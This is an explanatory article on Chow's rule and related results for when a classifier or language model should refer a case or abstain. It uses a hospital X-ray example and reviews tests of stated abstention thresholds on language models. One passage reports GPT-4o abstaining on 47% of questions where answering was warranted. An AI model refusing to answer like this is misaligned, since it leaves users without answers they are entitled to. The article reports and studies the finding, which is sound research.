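# Chow's rule and when a confidence threshold is the optimal referral policy

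## The decision to refer a case, and the quantities it depends on

Chow's rule is a result in statistical decision theory about automated systems that can either decide a case or hand it to a person, which is called a *referral*. It covers the simplest version of that choice, in which each mistake carries a fixed penalty and each referral carries a fixed penalty. The best policy is to refer exactly the cases in which the system's probability of being right is below a fixed cutoff. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters.

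The oldest systems of this kind are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of labels. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give two applications. Online platforms such as Facebook use an algorithm to filter out easily recognised inappropriate content, and human moderators screen the rest. Hospitals could use a neural network for triage, letting it read some chest X-rays alone and leaving the others to radiologists.

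A language model faces the same choice whenever it may reply "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating the scoring rule in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points for some stated $t$. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a model whose probability of being right is $p$ has an expected score of $p - 9(1-p)$ from answering, which is above zero only when $p$ is above 0.9. Nine of the ten existing benchmarks they examined instead grade answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A wrong guess then scores the same as "I don't know", so guessing every time gives the best expected score.

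When a chatbot declines a question, no designated person takes it over, and the user looks elsewhere or goes without an answer. Some refusals also fall outside the scope of this section. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, counts refusals over potential harm as abstentions, along with a plain "I don't know". A refusal over harm depends on the possible effects of the answer and only slightly on the probability that the answer is correct.

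An agent, meaning a language model that takes actions on a user's behalf, may stop and ask before it acts, often because it is unsure what the user wants rather than because it lacks a fact. In *Value of Information* (2026), the agent estimates how much the answer would improve the outcome, and asks only if that gain outweighs the user's time and effort. The estimate depends on how ambiguous the request is and how severe the consequences of a wrong action would be. The prompts in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) use a simpler rule. They tell the agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and to ask whenever the rating reaches a threshold $\theta$. A rating of 0.5 means that the goal leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. The rating doesn't include how bad a wrong guess would be, so the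 rule can account for the stakes only through the choice of $\theta$.

Asking a person differs slightly from handing the case over, because the agent gets an answer and then does the work itself. Either way, the agent compares the expected loss from going ahead now with the expected loss from involving the person, including the loss from taking up their time.

### The quantities, in one example

Suppose a hospital uses a tool to screen chest X-rays for pneumonia. The tool predicts positive or negative for each X-ray, and the hospital can either act on that prediction or send the X-ray to a radiologist. The X-ray is the *input*, $x$. The patient's true status, positive or negative, is the *label*, $y$.

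Two patients can have X-rays that look alike although only one of them has pneumonia, so an input determines only how probable each label is. The *posterior probability* $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability that the correct label is $k$, given the input $x$. If 92 of every 100 patients with X-rays like this one have pneumonia, the posterior probability of "positive" is 0.92. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that more training data will not reduce this uncertainty about the label. More information about each patient would help.

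*Model accuracy* on a case, $m(x)$, is the true probability that the tool's answer to $x$ is correct. *Confidence* is the probability that the tool gives to its own chosen answer. In the exact theory the tool has the true posterior probabilities and picks the likeliest label, so its confidence is the largest posterior probability, $\max_k \eta_k(x)$, and equals $m(x)$. Take two X-rays:

- On X-ray A the posterior probability of pneumonia is 0.92. The tool answers "positive" with confidence 0.92.
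- On X-ray B it is 0.30. The tool answers "negative" with confidence 0.70.

A real tool only estimates the posterior probabilities, so its confidence may not match its accuracy. A tool is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is weaker than having the right posterior probability for each case. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, a tool that labels every X-ray negative with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which X-rays a radiologist should see. Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as those from a broken sensor. In the exact theory, these inputs require no special treatment because they too have a true posterior probability, but a real tool's estimate of it may be worthless. Because the theory assumes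 true probabilities, a miscalibrated tool can refer the wrong cases even under the right rule.

A *loss* is a number for how bad an outcome is. Let one wrong label be the unit, so that a mistake has loss 1 and a correct label loss 0, whether the mistake is a missed pneumonia or a false alarm. (Few hospitals would regard those two as equally bad. The assumption keeps the arithmetic simple, and unequal costs change the rule.) The *conditional risk* is the expected loss from acting on the tool's answer, given the input. For any loss function $\ell$ and answer $h(x)$, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, define it as

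$$R(x) = \sum_y \eta_y(x)\,\ell(y, h(x)),$$

which adds up the loss under each possible truth, weighted by how probable that truth is. With a loss of 1 for every mistake it comes down to $R(x) = 1 - m(x)$. The conditional risk is 0.08 for X-ray A and 0.30 for X-ray B.

Referral also has a cost. The *review fee*, $f$, is the time or money a referral takes, excluding the cost of any mistakes the radiologist makes. If $f = 0.05$, the hospital regards twenty readings as costing as much as one wrong label. Franc and colleagues note that a referral cost is hard to state when its physical units differ from those of the cost of errors, as minutes of work differ from missed diagnoses.

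The radiologist also makes mistakes. *Human accuracy* on a case, $a(x)$, is the true probability that the person's answer is correct when the hospital refers a case with input $x$. The person may have information that the tool lacks, such as the patient's history, and $a(x)$ then averages over whatever that information might be. The *referral cost*, $c$, is the whole expected cost of a referral, fee and mistakes together:

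$$c = f + (1 - a(x)).$$

If the radiologist is right 90% of the time on both kinds of X-ray, $c = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15$. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) defines its cost of deferral the same way, as the expert's error plus a penalty. It also allows a penalty for using the classifier. Only the difference between the two penalties affects the choice, so we can set the classifier's penalty to zero and let $f$ be the extra cost of review.

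### Choosing case by case

Acting on X-ray A has an expected loss of 0.08 and referring it has an expected loss of 0.15, so the hospital should act. For X-ray B, acting has an expected loss of 0.30 and referring has an expected loss of 0.15, so the hospital should refer. A rule is *Bayes-optimal* if no other rule has a lower expected loss when the true probabilities are known. Here, the Bayes-optimal rule is to choose the action with the lower expected loss for each input separately. Under this rule, eight in a hundred X-rays like A will get the wrong label. Referral could prevent some of these errors, but referring all X-rays like A would have a higher expected loss than acting on them.

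It may not be obvious that choices made one at a time add up to the best average. To see why they do, let $r(x) = 1$ if the rule refers input $x$ and $r(x) = 0$ if it acts on the tool's answer. The average loss over all inputs is

$$L(r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1 - r(x))\,R(x) + r(x)\,c(x)\big],$$

with $c(x)$ written for the referral cost because it may vary with the input. For any single $x$ the bracket equals either $R(x)$ or $c(x)$, so it can never be less than the smaller of the two. Taking the smaller at every $x$ reaches that floor everywhere at once, and no rule can have an average below the average of the floors. Where $R(x)$ and $c(x)$ are equal, either action gives the same average.

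Suppose 60% of the hospital's X-rays are like A and 40% are like B. Acting on every answer gives an average loss of $0.6 \times 0.08 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.168$. Referring everything gives an average loss of 0.15, which is slightly better. Referring only the X-rays like B lowers it to $0.6 \times 0.08 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.108$.

The same reasoning covers the tool's choice of label. The best label for a given X-ray is the one with the lowest conditional risk, whatever the hospital does with other X-rays. Mozannar and Sontag prove this for the loss that counts only mistakes, with no review fee. The optimal classifier picks the most likely label, as it would if there were no expert, and the optimal rule refers the case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. So the tool can choose a label first and then decide whether to refer the X-ray.

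All of this requires that we can choose $r(x)$ separately for each input. If the radiologist has time for only 20 X-rays in every 100, the 40 like B cannot all be referred. Referring one then means not referring another, so no case can be decided on its own. The decisions would also depend on each other if the cost of a referral rose with the number of referrals, say because a tired radiologist makes more mistakes. A restriction on the form of the rule would have the same effect. For example, if the rule must separate inputs with a straight line, a line that handles one input correctly may mishandle a nearby one.

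### Character readers, and four words for one act

The problem came up early in machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, C. K. Chow (1957) considered characters corrupted by deteriorated printing or by noise in the reading device. He assigned weights in advance to the consequences of the system's decisions and looked for the design with the lowest expected risk. The resulting machine computed conditional probability densities and had a channel for each character, a rejection channel, and a network to compare them. VisionBib's annotated bibliography, *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, describes the paper as the first to bring rejection into classification. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and derived a general relation between the probability of error and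 the probability of rejection. Later authors tend to start with this second paper, and Franc and colleagues credit it with the model that assigns a loss to rejection. That date seems too late, because the 1957 paper already minimised expected risk in a system with a rejection channel, and Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution to the problem of minimising expected loss.

*Reject*, *abstain*, *defer* and *triage* all mean declining to act on the machine's own answer. Chow used *reject*, and much of the work on classifiers still does. Writers on language models mostly use *abstain*. Papers in which the model can pass cases to a human expert use *defer*, and *triage* appears in medical settings.

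The papers differ in how they model what happens after a case is referred. Many papers on rejection model no human. The system outputs either a label or a rejection symbol, which incurs the same loss for every input. *Learning To Help* (2024) notes that earlier papers seldom mentioned what happens after rejection. Mozannar and Sontag show that replacing the expert's loss with a constant $c$ turns their deferral problem into the older rejection problem, in which the system should answer only if it is at least $1 - c$ confident.

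The constant works as long as it covers the whole cost of a referral, both the review fee and the radiologist's errors. Suppose someone at the hospital enters only the review fee, 0.05. The rule then refers X-ray A, because its conditional risk of 0.08 is above 0.05. But the radiologist is wrong on 10% of such X-rays and the tool on only 8%, so the hospital pays for a less accurate reading. Every X-ray goes to the radiologist under this setting, and the average loss rises from 0.108 back to 0.15. Even the correct constant, 0.15, fits both kinds of X-ray only because the radiologist in this example is equally accurate on both.

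## Chow's rule: one cutoff when every referral costs the same

In the hospital example, the referral cost was 0.15 for both kinds of X-ray. When the referral cost is the same for every input, comparing expected losses reduces to checking confidence against a single cutoff. Let $L$ be the cost of any wrong label, and let a correct label cost nothing. (This $L$ is a fixed number, unlike the average loss $L(r)$ earlier.) Let $c$ be the referral cost, and take any input $x$.

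1. If the system answers with label $k$, it is wrong with probability $1 - \eta_k(x)$, so the expected loss is $L\,(1 - \eta_k(x))$.
2. The label with the largest posterior probability makes this loss smallest, so the best available answer has expected loss $L\,(1 - \max_k \eta_k(x))$.
3. A referral has expected loss $c$. It is the better choice when $c < L\,(1 - \max_k \eta_k(x))$, which rearranges to $\max_k \eta_k(x) < 1 - c/L$.
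4. Making the better choice at every input gives the lowest possible average loss, by the argument in the previous section.

The inequality that ends line 3 is Chow's rule. The cutoff depends only on the ratio $c/L$, so we can use a wrong label as the unit of cost, which makes $L = 1$ and the cutoff $1 - c$. If a hospital estimates that a wrong label costs \$2,000 and a referral costs \$300, its cutoff is $1 - 0.15 = 0.85$. Converting both costs to hours of work would give the same cutoff.

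Researchers differ on what to do when the largest posterior probability equals the cutoff. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, let the system answer, while Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, refer the case. The average loss is the same either way.

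With two labels, the rule refers cases in the middle of the probability scale. At $c = 0.2$, the system answers "positive" if the probability of "positive" is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and refers everything between. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the system never needs the exact probability, since the answer is "positive" whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Two yes-or-no classifiers are enough, one testing whether the probability is above 0.8 and the other whether it is above 0.2. The system gives their answer if they agree and refers the case if they don't. With more labels, one classifier per label tests whether that label's probability is above $1 - c$, and the system refers the case when none of them is.

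### How expensive a referral can be

A referral can cost so much that the rule never uses it. The $K$ posterior probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least $1/K$. For any case to fall below the cutoff, the cutoff must be above $1/K$:

$$1 - \frac{c}{L} > \frac{1}{K}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{c}{L} < 1 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

Answering is riskiest when all $K$ labels are equally likely. A guess is then right one time in $K$, so the expected loss from answering is never above $L(1 - 1/K)$. If the referral cost $c$ is higher than that, the system should never refer. The limit on $c/L$ is 0.5 for two labels, 0.9 for recognizing single digits and about 0.96 for recognizing 26 letters. For the same reason, a cutoff at or below $1/K$ refers nothing, so Fumera and colleagues start their search for good cutoffs there and raise them.

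A cost below the limit doesn't guarantee any referrals. If the hospital's tool had a confidence of at least 0.9 on every X-ray, a cutoff of 0.85 would send none of them to the radiologist.

Many papers, including one by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, assume $c < 0.5$ with $L = 1$, so a system with less than an even chance of being right always refers. With two labels this assumption excludes nothing of interest, because referring is never worthwhile when $c$ is above 0.5. With more labels it excludes cases where the system should answer even though it is probably wrong. Suppose a digit reader has $c = 0.7$, so its cutoff is 0.3, and its best guess at a smudged digit has probability 0.35. Answering has an expected loss of 0.65 and referring has 0.7, so the reader should answer. Answering when probably wrong would be a strange policy for medical diagnosis, but it may be reasonable for sorting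 post, where a mistake is little worse than a manual check.

### A person with constant accuracy

Suppose now that a referred case goes to a person who is right with the same probability $a$ on every case. With a wrong label costing $L$, the referral cost is $c = f + L(1 - a)$, where $f$ is the review fee, and the cutoff becomes

$$1 - \frac{c}{L} = a - \frac{f}{L}.$$

With $L = 1$ this is $a - f$. The system should decide a case itself unless the person's accuracy exceeds its own by more than the fee.

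Take $a = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$. The referral cost is $0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15$ and the cutoff is 0.85.

- On a case with confidence 0.82, acting has an expected loss of 0.18 and referring has 0.15. The system refers. The person lowers the probability of error from 0.18 to 0.05, a gain of 0.13 for a fee of 0.10.
- On a case with confidence 0.90, acting has an expected loss of 0.10 and referring still has 0.15. The system acts. The person would lower the probability of error by 0.05, which is half of what the review costs.

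The person is also more accurate than the system on the second case, but under the rule that case still isn't referred. Someone who compared the two accuracies and ignored the fee would set the cutoff at 0.95, and would incur a fee of 0.10 on each case like this one to save 0.05.

The cutoff is also 0.85 for the radiologist in the earlier example, with $a = 0.90$ and $f = 0.05$. The two hospitals would refer the same X-rays, but one radiologist would mislabel 10% of them and the other 5%.

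As the loss $L$ from a wrong label grows, the cutoff $a - f/L$ rises toward $a$ but never exceeds it, because the person's mistakes become more serious at the same rate as the system's. With $a = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, raising $L$ from 1 to 5 moves the cutoff from 0.85 to $0.95 - 0.02 = 0.93$, so the system now refers the case at 0.90. As before, with $K$ labels, referral can be worthwhile only if $a - f/L$ is above $1/K$. With two labels and $L = 1$, a reviewer who is right 55% of the time and charges 0.10 gives a cutoff of 0.45, which is below 1/2, so the system should never consult them.

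### Where the assumptions enter the proof

Line 1 multiplies the whole probability of error by one number $L$, so it assumes that every wrong label has the same loss. If a missed pneumonia has a larger loss than a false alarm, each kind of mistake needs its own term, and two cases with the same confidence can have different expected losses. The label in line 2 may then be the wrong choice too, since the most likely label may not have the lowest expected loss. A later section derives the two cutoffs that replace the single one.

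The rule uses exact posterior probabilities in line 2, to find the largest $\eta_k(x)$, and in line 3, to compare it with the cutoff. Fumera and colleagues stress that Chow's proof of optimality assumes these probabilities are known exactly. Even with poor estimates, the decision is right if the system identifies the most likely label and its confidence falls on the correct side of the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.8, estimating 0.96 when the true probability is 0.88 does no harm, but estimating 0.82 when it is 0.78 changes the decision. Estimates may be worst where errors can change the decision. Fumera and colleagues construct an example with two overlapping classes in which the estimates are wrong in the region of overlap, and no single cutoff on the estimated probabilities picks out the right cases to refer.

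The constant referral cost enters at line 3. If the cost depends on the input, the comparison in that line still holds, but the cutoff varies with the input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives this version of the rule for $L = 1$, with $1 - c(x)$ as the cutoff for input $x$. If the fee is 0.10 for an ordinary X-ray and 0.25 for one that requires a second image, and the radiologist is right 95% of the time on both, the cutoffs are 0.85 and 0.70. At confidence 0.80, the hospital should refer the first X-ray but not the second, so confidence alone no longer determines the decision. The same is true when human accuracy differs from case to case, because $c(x)$ depends on that accuracy.

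Line 4 needs there to be no limit on referrals, because a referral quota or an error limit ties the decisions together.

The proof doesn't require the cases to be independent or the labels to be balanced. The system can compute its confidence with any kind of model or method, provided that the result is the true posterior probability.

### The same rule in the scoring of language models

A test that takes off marks for wrong answers gives the test-taker the same decision. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, with its penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, an answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of

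$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t},$$

which is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when $p > t$. To see that this is Chow's rule, count the points lost relative to a correct answer, which earns 1. Abstaining loses 1 and a wrong answer loses $1 + t/(1-t) = 1/(1-t)$. So $c = 1$, $L = 1/(1-t)$ and the cutoff $1 - c/L$ is $t$. The limit for $K$ labels applies here too. On a question with four options the best choice is right with probability at least 0.25, so no model should ever abstain if $t$ is 0.25 or less.

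In the hospital the costs come first and the cutoff follows from them. A benchmark designer picks the cutoff and derives the penalty. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but they consider this impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They would allow the value of $t$ to be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the question states it. Their suggested values are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (They give the penalty for 0.75 as 2 points, which is a slip. The formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the break-even probability at two thirds.)

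The AMC mathematics contests and several Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers or have done so, as have some earlier tests of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed also stating the threshold, and adding the penalty to benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, instead of creating another specialised test. They argue that a hidden threshold forces a trade-off, because a model that often declines to answer scores better under a heavy penalty and one that answers more freely scores better under a light penalty. If the threshold is stated, one model could in principle be best at every threshold by answering more when $t$ is low and less when it is high. They call this ability behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it from accuracy and error rates at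 several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

### Tests of the stated rule

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a first test by the same four researchers. They used a version of the rule that is easier to describe, in which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1 - t$ gives back the original points, so the cutoff is the same. They asked four leading models of the time the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They also tried a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

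These are the mean scores at a penalty of 1 point, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score, and the consistency check raised it further. When the question didn't state the rule and the researchers counted only correct answers, the check lowered all four scores (from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5), so a developer optimizing for accuracy would have dropped it. Stating the rule also reversed the ranking of two smaller models. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every SimpleQA question and gets over three quarters wrong, yet on plain accuracy it scores slightly above GPT-5-mini, which often abstains. GPT-5-mini became the more accurate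 model once the instructions told both how the test scored abstentions.

The four leading models abstained more as $t$ rose, but at the stricter thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, without the consistency check, all of them scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. By the formula above, a negative score means that the share of a model's answers that were correct was below $t$. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. The models could also have estimated their chances fairly well but not compared those estimates with the threshold, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

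Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these explanations using much smaller models. The main set was 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of their training. Moon asked them 1,000 short factual questions using Kalai and colleagues' wording. At $t = 0.75$, all 12 scored below zero, between −0.23 and −1.08. When the prompt told them to answer everything, they got only 35% to 61% of the questions right, so frequent abstention was warranted.

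They did abstain often when the prompt gave them a phrase for doing so. On 500 of the questions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". This line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at $t = 0.75$, and from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule. The threshold had little effect by comparison. A higher threshold should raise the abstention rate, but raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it.

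With abstention above 90%, there was little room for a further rise, and a model could abstain that often and still follow the rule if it thought almost all of its answers had less than an even chance of being right. The results without the line are harder to reconcile with the rule. If a model's probability of being right on a question doesn't depend on the prompt's threshold, a model following the rule won't decline at one threshold and then answer at a higher one. Across five thresholds, models did this at least once on 1.4% to 40.1% of their questions, depending on the model, with a mean of 13.5%. Moon allows that the stated threshold might have shifted the model's estimate, or that some reversals might have been noise.

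Moon also tested whether models could apply the threshold when they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. The prompt showed each model its own answer to a question, the probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers in the prompt. On a scale where 0 means that $t$ has no effect on the decision and 1 means that the model follows the rule exactly, the average was 0.037. When Moon posed the same choice without a question, the average rose to 0.182, still far from 1. Two models with 14 billion parameters did better with the supplied probabilities (0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4), but their abstention on real questions rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points between $t = 0.5$ and $t = 0.9$. So small models, at least, seem to fail partly because they don't compare the probability with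 the threshold correctly. The result is harder to interpret because some models relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability.

Larger models seem to respond more to penalties, though not as the rule requires. In Moon's summary of other work, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that leading models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew but departed from the choices that would maximise their score. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. At such a low threshold a model should answer almost any question it can reasonably guess at, so GPT-4o was too cautious. Kalai and colleagues found the opposite error at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

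The alternative is to apply Chow's rule outside the model, by estimating the probability that the answer is right and comparing it with $t$ in ordinary code. Moon asked each small model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, and converted the model's response into a probability using questions with known answers. The share of questions answered now fell as the rule requires, from 46% at $t = 0.5$ to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and accuracy on those questions was 71%, 82% and 89%. The last figure is just short of the 90% needed for answering to be worthwhile on average, although the policy scored about the same as always abstaining.

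On the scale where abstaining earns $t$, the external cutoff beat always abstaining by 0.092 at $t = 0.5$, while the prompt with the "I abstain" line beat it by 0.025. A selector that knew which answers were correct would have beaten it by 0.237. At $t = 0.75$, Moon found no clear difference between the external cutoff and the prompt. These figures are somewhat inflated, since Moon fitted the conversion on answers to the same set of questions. When he fitted it on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, the external cutoff did worse than always abstaining at $t = 0.75$, because the probabilities were wrong even though the comparison with $t$ was still exact.

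Researchers have also tried to train models to make the comparison themselves. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the same points as a training reward, aiming for a single model that follows whatever threshold the user writes in the prompt. But a model trained this way can learn to abstain on everything, which is safe but useless at every threshold. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, drew a random threshold for each training example, and its developers blamed its failure on the noise this introduced. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it hadn't been trained on, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at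 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75), though Moon ran this version only once. But when the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" came before the question, this retrained model answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

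## Setting an error limit or a referral quota instead of a cost

Chow's rule sets its cutoff from the cost of a referral, which is often unknown, partly because review time and errors have no common unit. In *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, Pietraszek (2005) ran simulations with two-label classifiers and found that the cost he assigned to abstaining had a large effect on how many cases the classifier left undecided. He concluded that stated costs suit fields where the costs are already known, and may be hard to use where they have to be estimated. Guan (2019) gives the same reason for setting limits on abstention instead.

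A hospital may not know its costs but may know how many X-rays its radiologists can read. If 1,000 X-rays arrive each day and the radiologists can read 600, the hospital can refer at most 60%. Pietraszek calculates a quota this way, dividing the rate at which people work by the rate at which cases arrive. Or the hospital may have set a limit on errors in the readings it leaves to the tool, and want to refer as few X-rays as it can within that limit.

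Chow introduced the quota version along with the rule in 1957. He gave minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate as an alternative to minimizing the expected cost. Highleyman noted in 1962 that the two aims are equivalent if every error has the same fixed cost and every rejection has a smaller fixed cost.

### Selective risk and coverage

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides itself, and *selective risk* is its average loss on those cases. As before, $r(x)$ is 1 if the rule refers input $x$ and 0 if the system decides it, and $R(x)$ is the conditional risk. The coverage $\varphi$ and selective risk $S$ of a rule are then

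$$\varphi(r) = \mathbb{E}_x[1 - r(x)], \qquad S(r) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[(1 - r(x))\,R(x)]}{\varphi(r)}.$$

Minimising selective risk alone would be a mistake, because a system can usually lower it by referring almost everything. Two physicists, Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, warn of the same trap in quantum experiments that discard some of their outcomes. Unless discarding has a stated cost, throwing away all the data can look optimal. A referral rule therefore needs a cost or a limit, and there are three ways to supply one:

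- State a referral cost $c$, and minimise the average loss over all cases.
- State an error limit $\lambda$, and find the highest coverage whose selective risk is at most $\lambda$.
- State a quota $b$, the largest share of cases that the system may refer, and find the lowest selective risk with coverage of at least $1 - b$.

Pietraszek named the second approach the bounded-improvement model and the third the bounded-abstention model.

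Suppose a tool reads X-rays as positive or negative, every wrong label counts as 1, and the tool's probability of error on an X-ray is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The tool decides every X-ray whose probability of error is below a cutoff $t$, and the hospital refers the rest. The matching cutoff on confidence is $1 - t$, whereas in the scoring rule for language models $t$ was itself the cutoff on confidence. $R$, without an $x$, is the share of all X-rays that the hospital refers, and $E$ is the share of all X-rays that the tool decides and gets wrong.

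The share of X-rays with a probability of error below $t$ is $t/0.5 = 2t$, so $R = 1 - 2t$. The tool's average probability of error on those X-rays is halfway between 0 and $t$, so the selective risk is $t/2$. Multiplying the share by the selective risk gives $E = 2t \times t/2 = t^2$.

A referral cost of 0.2 gives $t = 0.2$ by Chow's rule. An error limit of 0.1 requires $t/2 \le 0.1$, so the largest allowed $t$ is 0.2. A referral quota of 60% requires $1 - 2t \le 0.6$, so the smallest allowed $t$ is also 0.2. Whichever of the three the hospital sets, the tool decides 400 of every 1,000 X-rays and gets 40 of those wrong, and the radiologists read the other 600.

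The 40 errors include only the tool's mistakes. If the radiologists mislabel 10% of the X-rays they read, they add 60 more. The stated cost of 0.2 has to include the radiologists' mistakes, but the error limit and the quota omit them. Omitting them does not worsen the choice of which X-rays to refer as long as the radiologists are equally accurate on every X-ray, which this section assumes.

### Why a quota leads to a cutoff

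The earlier case-by-case proof doesn't apply under a quota, but we can prove the result by swapping cases.

If a rule uses the whole quota but refers a group of cases with lower conditional risk than an equally large group it keeps, swapping the two groups reduces the selective risk without changing the coverage $\varphi$. When each group is a share $\delta$ of all cases, and the originally referred and originally kept groups have average risks $R_1$ and $R_2$, the reduction is $\delta\,(R_2 - R_1)/\varphi$. The best rule therefore never keeps a case with higher conditional risk than one it refers, so a cutoff on conditional risk separates the kept cases from the referred ones.

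The proof assumed that the rule uses the whole quota. A rule that uses less can refer its riskiest remaining cases until the quota is full, and removing those cases never raises the average risk of the rest.

In the example, suppose a rule decides the X-rays with probabilities of error from 0 to 0.10, from 0.15 to 0.20 and from 0.25 to 0.30. It decides 40% of the X-rays, as the quota allows, and has a selective risk of 0.1375. It refers the X-rays between 0.10 and 0.15, whose average probability of error is 0.125, but decides those between 0.25 and 0.30, whose average is 0.275. Each group is 10% of the total, so swapping them still meets the quota. The swap removes 15 errors per 1,000 X-rays and lowers the selective risk to 0.10.

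The same argument works for an error limit. If a rule meets the limit but isn't a cutoff rule, a swap lowers its selective risk without changing its coverage. The system can then decide more cases and stay within the limit, so the original rule didn't have the highest coverage.

Franc and colleagues, in work that appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023, proved that all three problems have solutions of the same form. The system picks the label with the lowest conditional risk and then

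- decides the case if $R(x) < t$,
- refers it if $R(x) > t$,
- and if $R(x) = t$, decides it with some fixed probability $\nu$.

The three problems differ only in how they determine $t$ and $\nu$. With a stated cost, $t$ equals the cost and any $\nu$ works. With a limit or a quota, $t$ and $\nu$ depend on how conditional risk varies across the population of cases. The result covers any number of labels and any loss function. It also covers a classifier that doesn't pick the best labels, as long as $R(x)$ is the risk of the label it does pick. The journal version describes the optimal rules for the limit and quota problems as previously unknown. That seems too strong for quotas, at least when the loss only counts errors, given what Chow and Highleyman had written about fixed rejection rates.

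### Cases exactly at the cutoff

The random choice matters when many cases have the same conditional risk. At the hospital from the first section, 60% of X-rays are like A (conditional risk 0.08) and 40% are like B (0.30). If the radiologist has time for only 20 in every 100, the cutoff is 0.30 and $\nu$ is one half, so the hospital refers half of the X-rays like B and none like A. The selective risk is then $(0.6 \times 0.08 + 0.2 \times 0.30)/0.8 = 0.135$.

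No stated cost would have led the hospital to refer half of the X-rays like B. If the cost is below 0.30, Chow's rule refers all of them (and below 0.08, those like A as well). If the cost is above 0.30, it refers none. At exactly 0.30, referring any share of them is equally good, so the cost is no reason to prefer half.

An error limit can split a group in the same way. With a limit of 0.1, the hospital can let the tool decide all the X-rays like A and 15% of those like B. Coverage is then 66%, compared with 60% if the tool decided only those like A. If the limit were 0.05, the hospital would have to refer every X-ray, because even the easier ones have a risk of 0.08.

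The choice within the group doesn't have to be random. The conditions that Franc and colleagues derive for an optimal rule fix only the share of borderline cases that the system decides, so the hospital could refer every second X-ray like B. If conditional risk varies continuously, as in the evenly spread example, almost no cases fall exactly on the cutoff, so no such choice is needed.

### The cutoff is higher than the error limit

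In the evenly spread example, the error limit was 0.1 but the cutoff was 0.2. The cutoff can be higher because the limit applies to the average over all the X-rays that the tool decides. Many of those have a probability of error close to 0, so some can be above 0.1 without the average exceeding the limit.

The system finds the cutoff by taking cases in order of increasing conditional risk for as long as the average risk of the cases taken so far stays within the limit. The last cases it takes have a higher risk than the average. Franc and colleagues write the cutoff as the limit plus a term that is never negative, which is 0.1 in the example.

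A cutoff of 0.1 would easily meet the limit, since selective risk would be only 0.05. But the tool would decide 20% of the X-rays instead of 40%, and radiologists would have to read the rest.

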